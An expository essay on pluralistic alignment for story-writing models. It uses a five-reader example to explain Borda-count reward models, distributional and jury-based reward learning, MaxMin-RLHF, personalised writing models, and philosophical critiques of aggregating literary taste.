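A conventional reward model is trained on choices that aren't labelled by rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, such a model ranks texts by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each text by its average chance of being preferred to the others. The proof assumes that every pair of texts is equally likely to be compared and that the model can give each text any reward.

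With only two stories, the Borda count agrees with the majority. If we add a slightly damaged copy of the careful story, all five readers prefer the original to the copy, and the two who hate the strange story prefer even the damaged copy to it.

| | Beats strange | Beats careful | Beats damaged copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange story | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Careful story | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
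| Damaged copy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The careful story now comes first because readers clearly preferred it to its own bad copy, although no reader has changed their mind about the two original stories. A developer who fills a dataset with weak imitations of one style could therefore accidentally raise the reward for good examples of that style.

The three admirers could reverse this by lying. If they claimed to prefer the damaged copy to the careful story, the careful story's average would fall to 40% and the strange story would win with 60%. Paid raters have little reason to lie, but novelists might if they wanted a model to write like their own school.

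Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always rank responses correctly by average satisfaction using anonymous comparisons, however many it has. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly need the information. The comparisons record how many users prefer each response but not how much it matters to them.

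Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much satisfaction can be lost this way. They call the person whose tastes a single reward represents a "mythical user", because there may be no real user with those tastes. In their model, satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and readers choose the text they like better with varying reliability. Suppose they pick a text worth 1 over a text worth 0 about 99% of the time. If each reader supplies one comparison, then for some populations no method can achieve more than about 39% of the best possible average satisfaction.

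Nash learning from human feedback reaches this theoretical limit, while ordinary training can do far worse, especially when a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Nash learning trains the language model to write texts that readers would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model that stays equally close to the original. It does this without fitting a reward to each text. In the example, it chooses the strange story with or without the damaged copy, because that story beats both of the others. This removes the effect of the damaged copy but does nothing for the two readers who hate the winner. The limit and the results for ordinary training describe worst cases, so they don't show how much satisfaction real readers would lose.

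### Predicting a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each text. In the simplest version it outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the developer fits both to the raters' choices with

P(A beats B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(SD of A² + SD of B²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. The strange story has a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.96, and the careful story has 3 and 0. The formula predicts that the strange story will win 58% of the time, close to the real 60%.

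The model can't learn the spread from comparing these two stories alone, because a smaller lead with a smaller spread would predict the same result. It has to use other pairings. A story that wins about 60% of the time against both masterpieces and duds must divide its readers. A second version predicts the probability of each of several scores, so it could represent one peak at 5 and another at 1, which a bell curve can't.

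The researchers tested both versions on chatbot answers that raters had compared for either helpfulness or harmlessness, without giving the reward model the criterion used. In the first version, the texts themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The combined figure was lower because the model's scores reflected the raters' different standards.

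They then scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, this reduced how often the second version preferred the harmful answer from 32% to 13%. Such caution makes sense for safety, but in fiction it would mean rejecting any story that a few people hated. A literary magazine might instead score a story near the top of its range, which reflects the views of its admirers. But careless choices also widen the range, so its width doesn't measure only differences in taste.

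*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which mentions story writing as a use, represents disagreement with a small set of reward models. The share of models that score one text above another should match the share of raters who prefer it, so three models in five would score the strange story higher. The set can match the raters even if one model's scores reflect extreme or undesirable views, so the paper measures how often each model disagrees with the population. A developer might want to remove such outliers from a chatbot, but in literature an outlier could also reflect the taste of the first reader to appreciate a new style.

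### Sorting raters into groups

If the dataset records who made each choice, a developer can look for groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, did this as follows:

1. Decide how many groups there are, and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.
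4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.
5. Train the language model, always working to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off at that moment.

Their tests used GPT-4 to imitate two groups of people with contrasting preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority but 42% for the minority, worse than guessing. The sorting method put every simulated rater in the right group after four rounds. But the researchers had created two distinct groups and set the method to find two, and real readers are unlikely to fall into such distinct groups.

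Rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so someone also has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before step 5 can find the worse-off group. Otherwise a group could look well off only because its rewards started from a higher number.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of raters explicit. Its system learns to predict each rater's judgement separately. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system repeatedly draws raters who fit, predicts their verdicts and combines them. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. With the five readers, replacing one admirer of the strange story with another reader who hates it would be enough to put the careful story ahead on average.

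Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging whether comments were toxic. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. A horror magazine could use the same design to make regular horror readers two thirds of its jury, and could present the result as that jury's opinion, not everyone's.

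*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) combines juries with a more efficient way to model their members. The method learns a small set of reward functions that all raters share and represents each rater as a mixture of them. One rater's mixture might be 70% "vivid language" and 30% "clear plot", although the learned functions need not have such clear meanings. The jury can then change as people's preferences change.

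### Adapting to one reader

Mixtures can also adapt a writing model to one reader. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, trained 16 small versions of a model to write stories, each rewarded for a different quality. A reader picks the story they prefer from each pair, and the method estimates how much the reader cares about each quality. It then averages the 16 versions in those proportions, which avoids training a new model for each reader.

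After 100 choices, simulated readers preferred the personalised model's stories to those of an equal mixture in 64.3% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, and after 500 choices they did so in 76.1%. Another language model played all of these readers, who included "Literary", who liked expressive prose, and "Librarian", who liked clear and coherent storytelling. The researchers kept only choices that stayed the same when the two stories swapped places, and real people are less consistent. At five minutes per pair, a person would need more than eight hours to make 100 choices.

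The only human test was small, with a single researcher playing two different readers. In tests with simulated readers, another way of estimating the proportions pleased them more in about two thirds of decided comparisons. Separate training for each reader also beat the method after 100 choices and matched it after 500.

In *StoryLens*, Cui, Mei and colleagues (2026) avoid asking readers for so many choices by using existing reviews. They collected reviews by 780 people on the book site Goodreads and had Gemini 3.1 Pro summarise each person's tastes in plot, characters, language, worldview and theme. Gemini also rewrote chapters of novels to suit different profiles. The researchers used rankings of these rewrites to train a reward model that scores a text for a given profile, then used the reward model to train another model to rewrite chapters. The reward model still outputs a single number,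 but the number for the same chapter can differ from reader to reader.

Ten people checked samples of the rankings and agreed with one another 81% of the time. But the Goodreads reviewers never read the rewrites, so the reward reflects how well a text seems to fit a description of someone's taste. In a separate pilot, ten participants rated their satisfaction with the original stories at 3.43 on average. Changing only the style raised this to 3.51, while adding scenes, emotion and detail that fitted the story raised it to 4.27. If that result holds up, a reader's profile needs to cover much more than preferred sentence length.

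Some evidence suggests that weighted mixtures are too simple for literary taste. When Marco and colleagues modelled their 101 readers separately, a method that allowed features to interact predicted preferences better than one that added them up. A fixed weight for sentence length, for example, cannot represent a reader who loves long sentences in a sad story but finds them tiresome in a funny one.

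### Experts and equal votes

Critics of pluralism may worry that it treats every reader's opinion as equally good. If the two readers who hate the strange story misunderstood it, protecting their satisfaction means giving weight to ratings based on a misreading.

A jury partly answers this objection, because a developer who wants Hume's qualified judges can fill every seat with them. But someone has to decide who is qualified, and Marco and colleagues warn that calling people "experts" can obscure differences in their training, taste and ideology. Experts may also be judging something other than literary quality. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 1975 experiment in which the publisher Houghton Mifflin received a retyped copy of *Steps*, Jerzy Kosinski's prize-winning novel, under a pseudonym. Several people there admired the writing, but the firm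 rejected the book. That could have been a sound commercial decision, and a reward model trained on such decisions would learn to predict what publishers buy.

Whoever collects the data also limits which readers a model can represent. A jury can't include Nigerian poets if none of them rated anything, and a method set to find two groups will find two. Gordon and colleagues reduce the problem by modelling individuals, so they don't have to assume that all members of a group agree. Shen and colleagues' method needs no data from other readers, but the researchers chose the 16 qualities, so a reader who cares about something else can express it only through those.

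### Readers who get only what they like

Serving each reader separately scored best in the example, but it assumes that tastes stay the same. A model that learned the taste of Hume's reader at twenty and never updated it might keep supplying Ovid for thirty years, and the reader might never discover Tacitus. Rewriting novels to suit each reader could make this worse, because even a book that someone else recommended would be adjusted to the reader's old taste.

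A developer could respond by sometimes ignoring the reader's preferences. If the two readers who prefer the careful story got the strange one a fifth of the time, their average satisfaction would fall from 3 to 2.6. That may be worthwhile if either of them comes to like the strange story, but a reward based on their present taste would reflect only the drop in satisfaction. Sorensen and colleagues argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, which is a reason to show readers a range of answers rather than personalise perfectly. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues followed readers for long enough to learn whether personalised stories narrow or widen their tastes.

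### One number for each reader

A reward model that scores each reader's response separately still represents those responses as numbers. Spizzirri objects that a system that keeps its objectives separate must still weigh them when it acts. The same objection applies to a system that keeps readers separate and then writes one story for all of them. Sorensen and colleagues concede that combining jurors' scores assumes commensurability, which many philosophers who believe in plural values would reject.

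Personalisation is a gain because it avoids weighing one reader's judgments against another's. But a personal reward model still weighs the different qualities a reader values against each other, so the critic who won't rank *Moby-Dick* and *Middlemarch* would get a model that ranks them.

Shen and colleagues' method might do better, because it estimates a range of weights that fit a reader's choices before averaging them. A developer could keep the range and count one story as better only if it scored higher under every plausible set of weights, much as Wang proposed with several reward models. The model could then leave the two novels unranked. But the range reflects uncertainty about the reader's weights, so it would shrink as the reader made more choices, while the critic might still refuse to rank the novels.

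### The categories themselves

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) makes the more basic criticism that a system can represent many people's judgements while giving them no say over what they are judging. Mushkani calls the result "ontological flattening", in which a contested idea becomes a fixed technical category that everyone then treats as neutral.

In one of Mushkani's cases, a project on public spaces, residents and community organisations proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. Participants then made 37,710 image comparisons. Training used majority votes to pick a winner from each pair, although people often gave a neutral verdict. They may have been unsure, seen a balance of good and bad, or thought that a picture couldn't answer the question. The trained model still did better than the original, but Mushkani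 objects to what the method left out.

The personalised story models have to fit a Goodreads reader's taste under five headings, so Sadler's objection to fixed criteria applies to them too. Learning from plain comparisons doesn't require naming the criteria, but it still assumes that a reader can judge a story by comparing it with another, without knowing who wrote it or why.

Mushkani accepts that every AI system has to simplify, but objects to simplifications that the people affected can't challenge. Mushkani's proposed remedies include keeping neutral and dissenting verdicts on record, letting participants revise the categories, and naming someone who must answer their objections. Mushkani has not yet tested whether these procedures produce better systems, and the cases all concern city streets and public spaces. Under these procedures, one of the five readers could refuse to score the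 strange story against the careful one, and the developer would have to record the refusal and reply to it.
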